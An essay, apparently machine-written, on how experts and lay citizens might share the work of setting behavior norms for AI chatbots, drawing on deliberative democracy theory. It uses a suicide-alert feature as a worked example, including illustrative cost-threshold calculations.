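# Dividing the work between experts and the public in setting norms for AI behavior

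## Who sets norms for AI behavior, and what there is to divide

A behavior norm is a stated rule or principle for what an artificial intelligence (AI) model should do in a certain kind of situation. Some norms are absolute, such as the rule that a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb. Others are defaults that the user can change. For example, a chatbot that normally avoids insults may mock a user who asks to be roasted. A document that sets out a company's norms is called a model specification. Two prominent examples are the Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

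The two documents differ in style. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, so that a model can tell which to follow when they conflict, and illustrates them with short examples. In one example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good reply supplies it without first making the user defend the business on ethical grounds. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that gives reasons. The company keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but it expects a model that has learned the reasons behind a norm to handle unforeseen situations better.

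The people who write a norm decide what a model is trained to do, but they only partly control how it behaves. Companies first have to turn the text into training material. At Anthropic, Claude does part of this work, using the constitution to generate sample conversations, suitable replies and rankings of possible replies, all of which can be used to train later versions. Staff then test the result. OpenAI, for instance, has released a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. Both companies acknowledge that their models still depart from the text, sometimes because a model gives the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to new situations.

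### The bodies that could contribute

At present, AI companies write the norms for their own models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names its authors, acknowledges outside reviewers, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Users have some control over their own conversations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI collects users' feedback on the boundaries but gives them no vote.

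One reason to give people outside the company more of a say is that the norms conflict. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that few people would object to any of these values but that they often conflict, and he calls the document "necessarily about trade-offs." OpenAI concedes that intelligence alone does not reveal which trade-offs to make and gives this as a reason not to leave the choice to ever more capable models, but the same reasoning applies to intelligent people.

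The lay public and expert bodies are the two broad groups that could share the work. A company or government consults the lay public as citizens or users, and expert bodies for their specialist knowledge.

The cheapest way to reach the public is a survey, which shows what many people want or believe, usually before they have discussed the matter with anyone. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many hoped for more time for life outside work, though users of one product are not a representative sample of humanity. A company can learn a lot about people's hopes this way, but very little about how to word a rule for a difficult case.

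A mini-public works on a smaller scale. It is a group of lay people who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations with reasons. Organizers usually draw the members by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. Hutton Ferris, in *Civic Virtue in the Deliberative System*, stresses that mini-publics are both temporary and designed, which distinguishes them from a parliament or a conversation in a bar. The drawbacks are that only a few people take part and that much depends on who designs the event and briefs the members.

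Expert bodies vary more. A standards committee brings together specialists, many of them from industry, to agree on technical documents that companies can follow and auditors can check. A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and its main product is the results. Councils of clinicians or ethicists give advice, such as which phrases suggest that a person is in danger or which interests a draft has overlooked. Such advice can come from a large, loosely organized group. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records work with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to how ChatGPT handles distressed users.

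### Judging the parts and the whole

None of these bodies looks adequate alone. The survey involves no discussion, the mini-public is tiny, and nobody elected the clinicians. Political theorists faced the same problem in studying deliberative democracy, the view that political arrangements are legitimate when free and equal citizens justify them to one another with reasons. Much of the research had examined forums one at a time. In 2012 Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors argued in the opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* that no single forum, however well designed, could make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate.

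They proposed studying the deliberative system, which is all the connected places where a society reasons about an issue, including legislatures, courts, the press, advocacy groups, schools and informal talk. Owen and Smith reproduce the definition in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*. It says that a deliberative system has a division of labor, in which some places do work that others could not do as well, and that the places depend on one another, so that a change in one brings about changes in others.

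*Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, by Holst and Molander, starts from three functions that Mansbridge and her co-authors assign to public deliberation. The epistemic function is to produce reasonably sound decisions, the ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens, and the democratic function is to make collective choice inclusive. Each function gives a test for a norm on how AI should respond to suicidal users. The norm passes the epistemic test if it rests on true beliefs about what helps, the ethical test if its makers treated people who have been suicidal as having views worth hearing, and the democratic test if those who will live under it had a part in choosing it.

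A process can do well on one test and badly on another. Holst and Molander start from what they call the fact of expertise, which is that modern societies cannot make sensible decisions without relying heavily on experts, and that lay people often cannot check the experts' reasoning directly. In their view, the case for using experts is epistemic, and any measure that makes the arrangement more respectful or inclusive has to balance what expertise can contribute against the harm it may do to the deliberation. An equal worry is that a panel of clinicians may reach a sound decision that the public has no reason to regard as its own.

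A single consultation should therefore be judged partly by what it adds to the wider system. The survey of 81,000 users would be poor as a self-contained exercise in democracy, since nobody in it had to answer anyone else's argument. It could still be valuable as one site among several if it revealed a concern that the drafters had missed and somebody then had to deal with that concern. Even an excellent mini-public adds almost nothing to the system if the company ignores its recommendations. Connections between sites can also spread mistakes. If the clinicians who brief a citizens' panel share a blind spot, the panel may inherit it, and the company will then hear the same mistake from two sources that look independent.

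Owen and Smith warn strongly against being too forgiving of the parts of a deliberative system. The political theorist Robert Goodin's version of the systems idea spreads the virtues of good deliberation over a sequence of institutions: party caucus, parliamentary debate, election campaign, and bargaining after the election. Together, these are supposed to do what one ideal discussion would have done. Owen and Smith object that such a system could meet this standard without any deliberation between citizens. They think citizens could not then see themselves as equals who reason together toward a shared judgment, and that the new reasons people discover only while arguing with one another might never appear.

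The objection applies well to AI companies. A company could run a survey, convene some clinicians, invite comments on a draft and call this public deliberation, even if no members of the public had debated the norm with each other. But the 2012 chapter does not support this, because Mansbridge and her co-authors want to judge the parts of the system as well as the whole. John Parkinson, one of the co-authors, had earlier written that a deliberative system would be strange if none of its elements met deliberative standards. It is reasonable to keep both tests. A consultation may be narrow if another part of the system makes up for what it lacks, but lay people should reason with each other somewhere in the system.

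### One norm, five kinds of question

Even the work of setting a single norm can be divided. One possible norm is that a chatbot should alert a trusted contact when a user seems to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI launched a feature of this kind in 2026, as Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*. Deciding whether to adopt this norm involves at least five questions, which call for different kinds of knowledge.

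- An aims question is about which outcomes or values a norm should serve. Is the alert there only to prevent deaths, or also to respect the user's privacy and their say over who learns of their distress?
- A trade-off question is about how much of one good to give up for another, including how much risk to accept. How many needless alerts are tolerable for each additional person in real danger whom the system picks up?
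- A prediction question is about what will happen if a model behaves in a certain way. Will users confide less in a chatbot once they know that it may contact somebody?
- A measurement question is about how to test whether a model follows a norm or achieves its aim. How could anyone find out how many people in danger the system missed?
- A drafting question is about how to word a rule so that it is clear and covers unusual cases. What wording would deal with a user who has become afraid of the very person they named?

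An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off question differs from the factual ones around it. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them are in serious danger. On a sensitive setting, the detection software flags 90 percent of those in danger and 1 percent of everybody else, producing 900 justified alerts and 9,990 needless ones. On a strict setting, it flags 60 percent of those in danger and 0.1 percent of everybody else, producing 600 justified alerts and 999 needless ones. Moving from strict to sensitive identifies 300 more people in danger but adds 8,991 needless alerts, or about 30 for each additional person identified.

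Statisticians can try to measure that figure of 30, and clinicians can try to predict how much good an alert does when it reaches a worried friend and how much harm it does when it reaches the wrong person. But these estimates don't determine whether 30 is too many. Somebody has to decide how bad it is to reveal a person's private conversation needlessly, compared with leaving someone alone in danger.

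The factual questions matter too. Chatterjee notes that setting up OpenAI's feature may be difficult for someone in crisis. If the people who most need a contact never name one, a well-chosen alert threshold will do little for them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found that a related safeguard did not alert parents. A company can settle the aim, strike a defensible balance and announce the norm, and still have a product that doesn't meet it.

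Drafting rules is more than clerical work. OpenAI sets itself the demanding standard that, given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write a reply that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rule. The phrase "seems to be at risk" doesn't meet this standard, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it covers a novelist working on a suicide scene or a user describing an attempt from ten years ago. Examples help only if they deal with cases like these, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the October 2026 Model Spec have answers so obvious that they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case.

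The five kinds of question also overlap. OpenAI reports that its 2025 update cut the share of replies falling short of its desired behavior by 65 to 80 percent. This is a measurement, but it depends on what the company counted as desirable, which is a question about aims. Holst and Molander argue more generally that questions about what is and what ought to be are logically distinct, even though policymakers usually face them mixed together, and that the lack of a sharp border between two things does not show that they are the same.

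This classification is provisional. It is useful to the extent that lay people and experts differ in how well they answer the different kinds of question, which is an empirical matter. The best-known proposal, that citizens should choose the aims and experts the means, would assign questions about aims to the public and questions about prediction and measurement to experts. It is much less obvious who should handle the trade-offs and the drafting.

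## The argument for giving citizens the aims and experts the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano made the best-known case for having citizens choose the aims and experts the means. His chapter *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012) addresses a problem for anyone who believes in democracy, which is that citizens should rule as equals even though some know far more than others about the things good policy depends on. Christiano thinks citizens can stay in charge of a society whose workings they mostly don't understand, as long as they choose its basic aims. He was writing about states, and some of what his argument relies on has no obvious counterpart in an AI company.

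### Why citizens should choose the aims

Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, says that a state has urgent moral tasks, such as establishing justice and basic security, but that people disagree about what justice requires. Each person judges from limited experience and with biases, so the disagreements partly reflect conflicts of interest. People therefore have reason to want a procedure that treats them as equals in a way they can see. Christiano calls this public equality and argues that only democracy provides it when a group has to make binding decisions despite such disagreement.

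It follows that better judgment does not entitle anyone to more power. If a state gave extra votes to its most competent citizens, somebody would have to define competence, and people would disagree about the definition too. Those with fewer votes would have good reason to think their interests counted for less. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to the aims of a behavior norm. If a council of clinicians decided that a chatbot should always put a user's survival before their privacy, a user who weighs the two differently could ask why the clinicians' weighting should prevail, and the clinicians' greater knowledge of suicide would not be a sufficient answer.

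Christiano would leave the means to experts, even though equality alone would suggest that citizens should choose them too. As Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Christiano thinks law, economics and other specialized fields are too complex for most citizens to grasp well. Citizens lack the time rather than the talent, since they have full-time jobs.

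Christiano, comparing direct with representative democracy, also thinks that people gain control by dividing the intellectual work. To illustrate with invented numbers, if everybody voted on every detail, each person might have 10 units of control over the outcome, because so much effort would be wasted. With a division of labor, officials might have 40 units each and ordinary citizens 15. Christiano prefers the unequal arrangement because even the people with the least power have more than before. Nobody can measure control in such units, and the argument fails if the division of labor leaves ordinary citizens with less control than they had before, such as 5 units.

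Citizens choose the aims, which Christiano, as quoted by Ivanković, defines to include "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values." A non-instrumental value is something people care about for its own sake. Privacy may be one, whereas the speed of an alert matters only for what it brings about. The slogan about aims and means is therefore slightly misleading, because Christiano also lets the public decide trade-offs, at least where both goods matter in themselves. In the example of the trusted contact, citizens would decide how many needless disclosures to accept for each additional person in danger detected, while experts would predict the effects of an alert and measure how well the detection software works. Principles of equal justice limit the citizens' choice. A majority could not, for instance, adopt a norm that protected the privacy of some groups and not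 of others.

### Tying expert work to the public's aims

In this picture, political parties and civil society groups put together packages of aims, and citizens choose among them, mostly as consumers, rather than drafting aims themselves. A party that ignores its supporters' values, or fails to notice when they change, risks its survival. This part of the argument transfers badly to AI. A company's model specification is a single package, and no candidates offer rival ones for people to vote on. A user who dislikes it can only complain or switch to another chatbot, which will differ in many other ways too.

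In Christiano's chapter, experts act as an "external filter," a phrase Moore (2020) quotes in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*. They rule out proposals that depend on theories the relevant sciences have rejected, and citizens and politicians choose among the rest. Suppose someone proposed that a chatbot should alert a contact only when it is certain that the user will attempt suicide. Experts would rule this out if no method could provide that certainty.

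Since most citizens cannot check the filter themselves, Christiano relies on chains of overlapping understanding. An economist can explain much of what they know to a policy analyst, who can explain a good part of it to a politician or a well-informed journalist, who can explain it to the public. Each person needs to understand only their neighbors in the chain. For the alert norm, the chain might run from the statistician who tested the detection software, through a clinician who knows both suicide research and the product, to a health reporter and then to users.

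The chapter adds other safeguards. Experts may share the aims of the people they work for, and those who mislead the public may face sanctions. In a diverse civil society, experts with different outlooks also compete in public controversies, which makes it harder for one group to dominate.

Citizens also have an indirect role in judging whether policy serves the aims they chose. Ivanković notes that this could mean either that agencies track a policy and report the results to the public, or that citizens simply look at how things turn out. An alert norm would need the first, because hardly anybody will hear of it if the software misses a user in danger or sends a message to an abusive husband.

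Ivanković's main complaint is that Christiano pays too little attention to how choices are presented. People often choose differently when the same problem is worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the earlier example, the sensitive setting produced 900 justified alerts and 9,990 needless ones among a million users. An expert could truthfully tell the public that 99 percent of the users who are not in danger will trigger no alert that week, or that eleven out of every twelve alerts will be needless. If the public heard only one of these figures, its choice of setting might well depend on which one. Ivanković wants to count people who understand such effects among the experts on whom a democracy relies. That seems right, but it also gives them considerable influence over aims that citizens are meant to choose. One precaution would be to have people with opposed views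 agree on the wording, or to show both figures.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher extends the public's role to choosing what scientists investigate. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he calls science well ordered when its research agenda matches the one that people with different outlooks would settle on after learning from experts what research could achieve and listening to one another's needs. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) contrasts Kitcher's approach with Christiano's. Kitcher looks for a consensus that emerges as people repeatedly adjust their views to what better-informed people teach them, while Christiano looks for procedures that reliably lead to true beliefs and good decisions.

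Kitcher's addition matters for AI norms because people cannot weigh an effect that has not been studied. A company might measure how many users in danger its software identifies but never follow up with the people whose friends received a needless alert about them. The public would then have figures on safety but none on privacy, even if it cared strongly about both. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on an ideal discussion. Somebody has to work out what that discussion would conclude, and if experts do this, they regain much of the power.

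### Values in the choice of means

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, doubts that aims and means can be separated in the way that Christiano's model requires. Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, quotes her objection from *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Lafont says that the model leads people to think that citizens need to justify only the basic aims to one another, and not the laws and policies that serve as means. Many important debates do not fit this model. For example, a rule about school bathrooms can become a matter of public debate even though it may look like an administrative detail.

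The alert norm has details of this kind. A company could reduce needless alerts by having staff read the conversation before an alert goes out. An engineer might correctly describe this as a means to greater accuracy, but it also lets strangers read what a person wrote at perhaps the worst moment of their life. A citizens' panel that had voted for "accurate alerts that respect privacy" might be dismayed to learn that the company had carried out its wishes this way.

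Even measurement involves values. Holst and Molander use the example of regulating a toxin. Before scientists can measure its bad effects, somebody has to decide whether to count only economic costs or also how the harm falls on different groups. They also have to decide which indicators of health to use, and whether some environmental damage is acceptable for economic reasons. Finally, they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be (philosophers call this inductive risk).

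Still, Holst and Molander think the objection proves less than its supporters believe, because measuring an effect is a relatively technical job once people have decided what counts as a bad effect and which standards to apply. Herzog similarly replies to Lafont that some debates do fit Christiano's picture, and suggests climate engineering and the regulation of chemicals as examples. She asks what citizens should do when two camps of experts recommend rival strategies that only someone with detailed knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology could compare.

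Christiano can also reply that, since he gives the trade-offs to the public, experts should hand back any choice of means that turns out to involve a new trade-off between things people value for their own sake. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice someone has to notice the trade-off, and Holst and Molander themselves warn that experts may overlook the evaluative side of a problem. The engineer who thinks of staff review as a matter of accuracy will not hand that choice back. So an expert body needs people whose job is to look for such choices, and the public needs a way to reclaim questions that experts have wrongly treated as technical.

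### Aims that change when people learn the price

In the 1920s the philosopher John Dewey compared the public to a person wearing a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. The comparison illustrates the division between aims and means, but Herzog (2024), in *Citizen Knowledge*, finds it misleading. The first repair may not work or may cause new discomfort, a better one may cost more, and what is comfortable this week may conflict with what the wearer wants over a year. The wearer may have to reconsider what they want from the shoe, and to do that they need to keep talking to the shoemaker.

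People first considering the trusted contact could easily say that the aim is to prevent every death they can. They might reconsider on learning that moving from the strict to the sensitive setting means about 30 needless alerts for each additional person identified. They might reconsider again if users stopped confiding in the chatbot. Under a strict division of labor, in which citizens state their aims only once, the experts would then be serving an aim that the citizens no longer held.

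Christiano can accept most of this. He expects packages of aims to form slowly and to respond to changes in what people value, and he wants the chains of understanding to show citizens how far policy has realized their aims. Nobody can settle a trade-off without some idea of what each choice would gain and lose. His proposal is therefore best read as a loop in which the public states provisional aims, experts work out what several options would require giving up, and the public chooses again. Moore describes a version of this by the political theorist Josiah Ober, who draws on ancient Athens. In Ober's version, a procedure identifies and openly weighs the relevant expert opinion, the results shape a set of options, and the full body of citizens decides between them.

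In a loop of this kind, each return to the public takes months, and AI companies revise their models faster than that. The process also gives considerable influence to whoever prepares the options and estimates their downsides. And when people change their minds after a briefing, an observer cannot always tell whether they learned something or gave in. People should still be free to change their answers, but recording the first ones would let others see what changed and ask why.

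### What lay people know

The arguments so far assume that lay people learn the facts from experts. A study of sheep farming by the sociologist Brian Wynne (1989) is the standard counterexample. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive cesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Government scientists expected the contamination of the sheep to fade within weeks. They had relied on research into clay soils, but the grass kept taking up cesium from the acidic peat of the uplands, and restrictions on some farms lasted for years. Wynne found that the officials had also ignored what the farmers knew about their land and animals. For example, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a soil treatment. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly there, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

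Moore thinks this case shows that experts who work on policy may define legitimate expertise too narrowly. In another of his examples, from the early years of AIDS, activists learned enough of the science to challenge how researchers ran clinical trials. They also needed leverage to get a hearing, and they had it because the researchers needed patients and the activists could threaten to withhold their cooperation.

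Christiano's defenders can reply that the farmers were experts. Christiano borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert in a field as someone who has far more true beliefs about it than most people, enough to pass some threshold, and the skill to test ideas and apply them to new problems. This definition doesn't require a degree. Holst and Molander likewise accept practical experience as a source of expertise, and Herzog includes nurses and Indigenous communities among the groups that have it. On this reply, the ministry's mistake was failing to recognize half of the experts, rather than trusting experts over lay people.

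The reply is a good one, but it affects how to recruit people. The people who know what happens after a chatbot contacts someone's mother are those it has happened to and their mothers. If one person in 200 had such experience (the figure is invented), a panel of 100 people chosen by lot would have a 61 percent chance of including none of them. An organizer who wants their knowledge has to look for them and consult them for it, separately from whatever say they have as citizens. A woman whose family received a needless alert can describe what it did to her, and perhaps point to a harm that no clinician had thought of, but she cannot say how often it happens. Holst and Molander add that lay testimony may correct an expert body's biases or may lead it to give too much weight to irrelevant or plainly invalid arguments.

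### Whether ethicists are experts on aims

Some people may know more than others about values, as some do about facts. This possibility matters because AI companies consult ethicists, and because Christiano's argument seems to depend on there being no experts on aims.

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl denied that moral expertise exists. According to Holst and Molander, he held that there is no moral knowledge because there is no method for showing that a moral judgment is valid for everyone. He did not reduce moral questions to matters of taste, however, and he allowed that people can argue about them from reason and experience. By contrast, the philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. Singer's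 claim is partly empirical, and experiments on ethicists' judgment can test it.

Holst and Molander side with Singer, provided that moral questions are open to rational argument. Anyone who believes that moral statements only express feelings will think there is nothing for an expert to know. For Holst and Molander, a moral expert has a competence that comes from training, not a better character or a special inner sense. They also distinguish modest from ambitious moral expertise. A modest expert clarifies what a value means, works out what follows from it and finds conflicts between values. An ambitious expert argues for a particular ranking of values, for example by defending one principle for distributing health care as the right one.

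People make mistakes that a modest expert could correct. Ivanković discusses the philosopher Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he believes it would break his fast, although in her telling his religion's doctrine plainly permits it. Ivanković replies that people can be wrong in this way only about values they take from an outside authority, but he concedes that they may also hold values that contradict each other. For example, someone might demand that a chatbot never reveal a conversation and also that it always call for help when a life is in danger. An ethicist could usefully point out that these demands conflict when calling for help would reveal the conversation.

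The ambitious kind is harder to fit into a democracy. Lay people would have to decide which moral philosophers to believe, with even less evidence than they have for judging engineers, whose bridges stand or fall. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, defend the idea that one person can pass on moral reasons to another by testimony, so it need not be absurd to take an ethicist's word for something. But they also distinguish a moral community's theoretical task of working out what is valuable and how to rank it from its practical task of acting together. An ethicist's testimony might help with the theoretical task, but it is harder to see how it could replace a joint decision.

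Christiano's own argument for letting citizens set the aims holds even if Singer is right, because it doesn't assume that everyone is equally good at ethics. He argues that people disagree, including about who is good at ethics, and that those who lost their say would have reason to think their interests counted for less. An ethicist who has found the correct balance between privacy and safety therefore has to persuade people, like any other citizen with a good argument.

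### Who does the reasoning

A division of labor can meet all these objections and still leave most people with very little to do. Owen and Smith see this danger in theories of the deliberative system generally. They criticize Goodin's sequence of institutions, and also a family of theories on which a system is deliberative if decision-makers are presented with a wide range of perspectives and discuss them well, regardless of how those perspectives arose. An AI company whose staff worked conscientiously through thousands of public comments would do well on both criteria.

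Owen and Smith make two objections to this. First, it treats people's perspectives as already formed, when institutions help to form them, and a reform that produces more perspectives may only have divided people further. Second, it assumes that citizens can produce good reasons and choose good decision-makers, although they develop these abilities largely by deliberating. Both objections weaken Christiano's comparison of citizens with consumers. People who only choose from packages prepared by others may gradually get worse at choosing.

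One proposed remedy, which Owen and Smith trace to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is that every practice should at some point be justified through public deliberation, even if the practice itself is not deliberative. For AI, this would mean that the public should at least discuss who decides what, such as whether clinicians alone should set the alert threshold. Owen and Smith doubt that such discussions happen often enough, because debates about the character of a whole political system are rare and tend to come with constitutional crises.

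Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can identify with the laws they live under and endorse them as their own. She therefore rejects any arrangement that expects them to defer blindly to others, whether to experts or to mini-publics, which are randomly chosen panels of citizens. She imagines a political system that hands most decisions to such panels and keeps changing their members. Nobody in this system dominates anybody else, since everyone has the same chance of selection. But citizens would still be alienated from the decisions if they could not tell whether these rested on reasons they could reasonably accept.

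It might make little difference to a chatbot user whether 12 clinicians or 100 strangers chose the alert threshold, because in both cases the user had no part in the reasoning and cannot follow it. The members of a mini-public resemble the user more than the clinicians do, so they may care about the same things, but the user still cannot see why they decided as they did.

Herzog replies that deference to experts need not be blind. People can have good reasons to believe that somebody knows more than they do, and the real difficulty is recognizing the experts and knowing what to do when they disagree. This seems right for questions of prediction and measurement, but it helps much less with trade-offs, which more knowledge does not settle. Lafont's worry is also weaker when people can opt out of a norm. She writes about laws, which bind everyone, whereas a user can decline to name a trusted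 contact. Her worry is stronger for norms that users cannot switch off, and for products that people have come to depend on at work or at school.

Moore addresses the same worry by looking at the role of experts. In a 2016 article, *Deliberative elitism?*, he treats that role as a special case of the general problem of how different moments of deliberation should relate to one another and to the public watching them. The elitism of the title is the risk that some people deliberate while the rest only watch. Moore argues that those watching should be able to judge the experts' authority and discuss what the division of labor is for. He develops this idea in his book *Critical Elitism*, where he calls for reflective judgments about experts even from citizens who choose not to take part.

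His later article describes three ways to organize such judgment. In what he calls representative expertise, elected politicians delegate limited power to experts and supervise them. Citizens only have to make their problems known, but politicians need their own research staff to question the experts effectively. In participatory expertise, lay people and experts meet, usually in a mini-public. The lay members have to learn enough of the experts' language to weigh what they hear, but not enough to do the experts' work. In associative expertise, a group such as the AIDS activists organizes expert knowledge around its own members' interests and does not claim to be impartial.

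For the alert norm, a legislative committee could summon the company's safety staff, a panel chosen by lot could question clinicians and statisticians, and an organization of suicide attempt survivors could commission its own analysis of the company's data. An AI company that writes its own norms most obviously lacks supervision by elected politicians. Without it, the company can choose the panel's questions and decide whether to talk to the survivors.

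These arrangements can also interfere with each other. Associations are good at exposing the value judgments in technical advice, but constant challenges can make a solid expert consensus look shaky. Experts know this, and some respond by hiding their doubts. Moore cites a committee on safe radiation levels that deliberately presented a united front, and economists who voice reservations about trade policy only in private. Organizers of mini-publics often exclude members of groups organized around the issue, to keep well-organized interests from dominating. This makes the panel's verdict easier for outsiders to trust, but it also removes some of the people who know most. An AI company would do better to have the survivors' organization testify before the panel than to choose between the two.

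### What a body advising on AI behavior would have to do

The most practical proposals come from Holst and Molander, who suggest three kinds of measures for holding experts to account. The first is rules of conduct. Experts should base their advice on scientific methods where these exist, argue explicitly for their conclusions and publish the background material. Whoever appoints them should review their performance and exclude people with a bad record or a stake in the matter. The second exposes experts' judgments to criticism from peers, other disciplines, officials, informed stakeholders and sometimes the general public. Experts should have to defend their crucial assumptions to these critics and say what they do not know. The third concerns working conditions. Someone working alone tends to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and members of a like-minded group may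 reinforce one another's errors, so Holst and Molander prefer teams whose members think differently.

Under these measures, members of a council that advises on the alert norm would disclose any payments from AI companies. The council would publish the studies behind each recommendation and mark which parts of the recommendation were predictions and which were judgments about what matters. If it had predicted that few users would stop confiding in the chatbot, somebody would later compare the prediction with what happened and consider the result in the next round of appointments. Privacy lawyers, statisticians and people who answer crisis lines would question the clinicians' draft before it reached the company. The council would also state the limits of its competence, including that it cannot say how much loss of privacy is justified to save a life.

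Lay people would also have a part. Holst and Molander take four ways to democratize expertise from the sociologist Peter Weingart: use relevant lay knowledge, give lay people access to expert knowledge, give them access to the experts, and let them influence who the experts are. They add a fifth, considering political and social representation when choosing among qualified experts. They acknowledge that these measures do not always improve the advice. Some evidence suggests that experts deliberate worse in public, and Holst and Molander discuss a proposal to keep the experts' discussions confidential while publishing the information that went into them.

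The European Commission's rules already contain much of what Holst and Molander propose. Under these rules, departments should look beyond their usual contacts and include divergent views, and experts should identify their evidence and any remaining uncertainty. Holst and Molander cite the rules to show that their proposals are feasible, but caution that practice seldom matches formal rules.

Herzog doubts that accountability is enough on its own. Formal targets easily turn into box-ticking. Research involves so many small judgments about values that an auditor would have to repeat the whole study to check them all. In a very specialized field, the only people competent to judge a colleague's work may be that colleague's friends and rivals. Hostile groups can also exploit demands for accountability. In 2009, somebody leaked the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia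 and quoted them out of context to suggest fraud. Few people may understand both suicide prevention and how language models behave in long conversations, so independent reviewers are likely to be especially hard to find in this case.

She proposes a partnership in which experts and society each have obligations. Expert communities should certify their members' competence, keep their knowledge up to date, protect colleagues who hold responsible but unpopular views, and speak out against people who fake expertise. When they report a finding, they should include the caveats and value judgments behind it. They must also correct old habits of listening to some kinds of expert and not others, such as doctors but not nurses. Society, in turn, should fund the experts' work adequately, shield it from commercial and political pressure, and help decide what needs research. Formal rules are kept in reserve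 for blatant abuse.

On Herzog's model, a council would have to last long enough for experts and citizens to learn from each other, so two meetings before a product launch would not be enough. The company would have to give it data on how the norm was working, including embarrassing data. Members who disagreed with the majority could publish their dissent. Crisis-line volunteers would sit on the council alongside psychiatrists. Most awkwardly for the companies, at least some of the money would have to come from elsewhere, because Herzog's examples of corrupted expertise mostly involve an industry paying for advice about its own products, as when tobacco firms paid scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

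Herzog is probably right that rules achieve little without good faith. But in a partnership, each party must also be able to hold the other to the agreement, and a council cannot do that if the company appoints it, pays it and can dissolve it. For such a council, the provisions in Holst and Molander's list that outsiders can check (published reasons, declared interests, a record of past predictions) seem like the place to start, because checking them doesn't require trusting the company.

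## Formal models of splitting and recombining a decision

Experts who keep their predictions separate from their value judgments still face the problem of inductive risk, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, given how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no scientist can avoid this value judgment, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one requires judging that the evidence is strong enough. Most people would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

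The same reasoning applies to the release of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would fail once in 100 tries, and at least 92,097 if it would fail once in 10,000.

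A common reply to Rudner is that scientists can simply report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 8 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8 percent, so the problem returns. His answer seems to do limited damage to the reply, because an expert can report a range, and a small error in the estimate often doesn't change what anyone should do. The original reply also suggests that experts could estimate the probability while the public says how bad each mistake would be.

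### The threshold for an alert

A simple formula combines the two. Let p be the probability that a user is in crisis, c_FP the cost of a needless alert (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed crisis (a false negative). "Cost" means how bad the mistake is, in any unit. An alert is a mistake only if the user is not in crisis, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Silence is a mistake only if the user is in crisis, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Alerting is better when p × c_FN is greater than (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

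p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also do harm, as when a justified alert reveals a private conversation. In the simple version, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless alert. If a miss is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

In the earlier example, the detector's sensitive setting flagged 900 of the 1,000 users in crisis and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so a flagged user has an 8.3 percent chance of being in crisis (900 out of 10,890). If the public thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 10 percent, and the chatbot should not alert anyone when the detector flags a user. It should send an alert if the public thinks a miss is 19 times as bad, because the threshold is then 5 percent.

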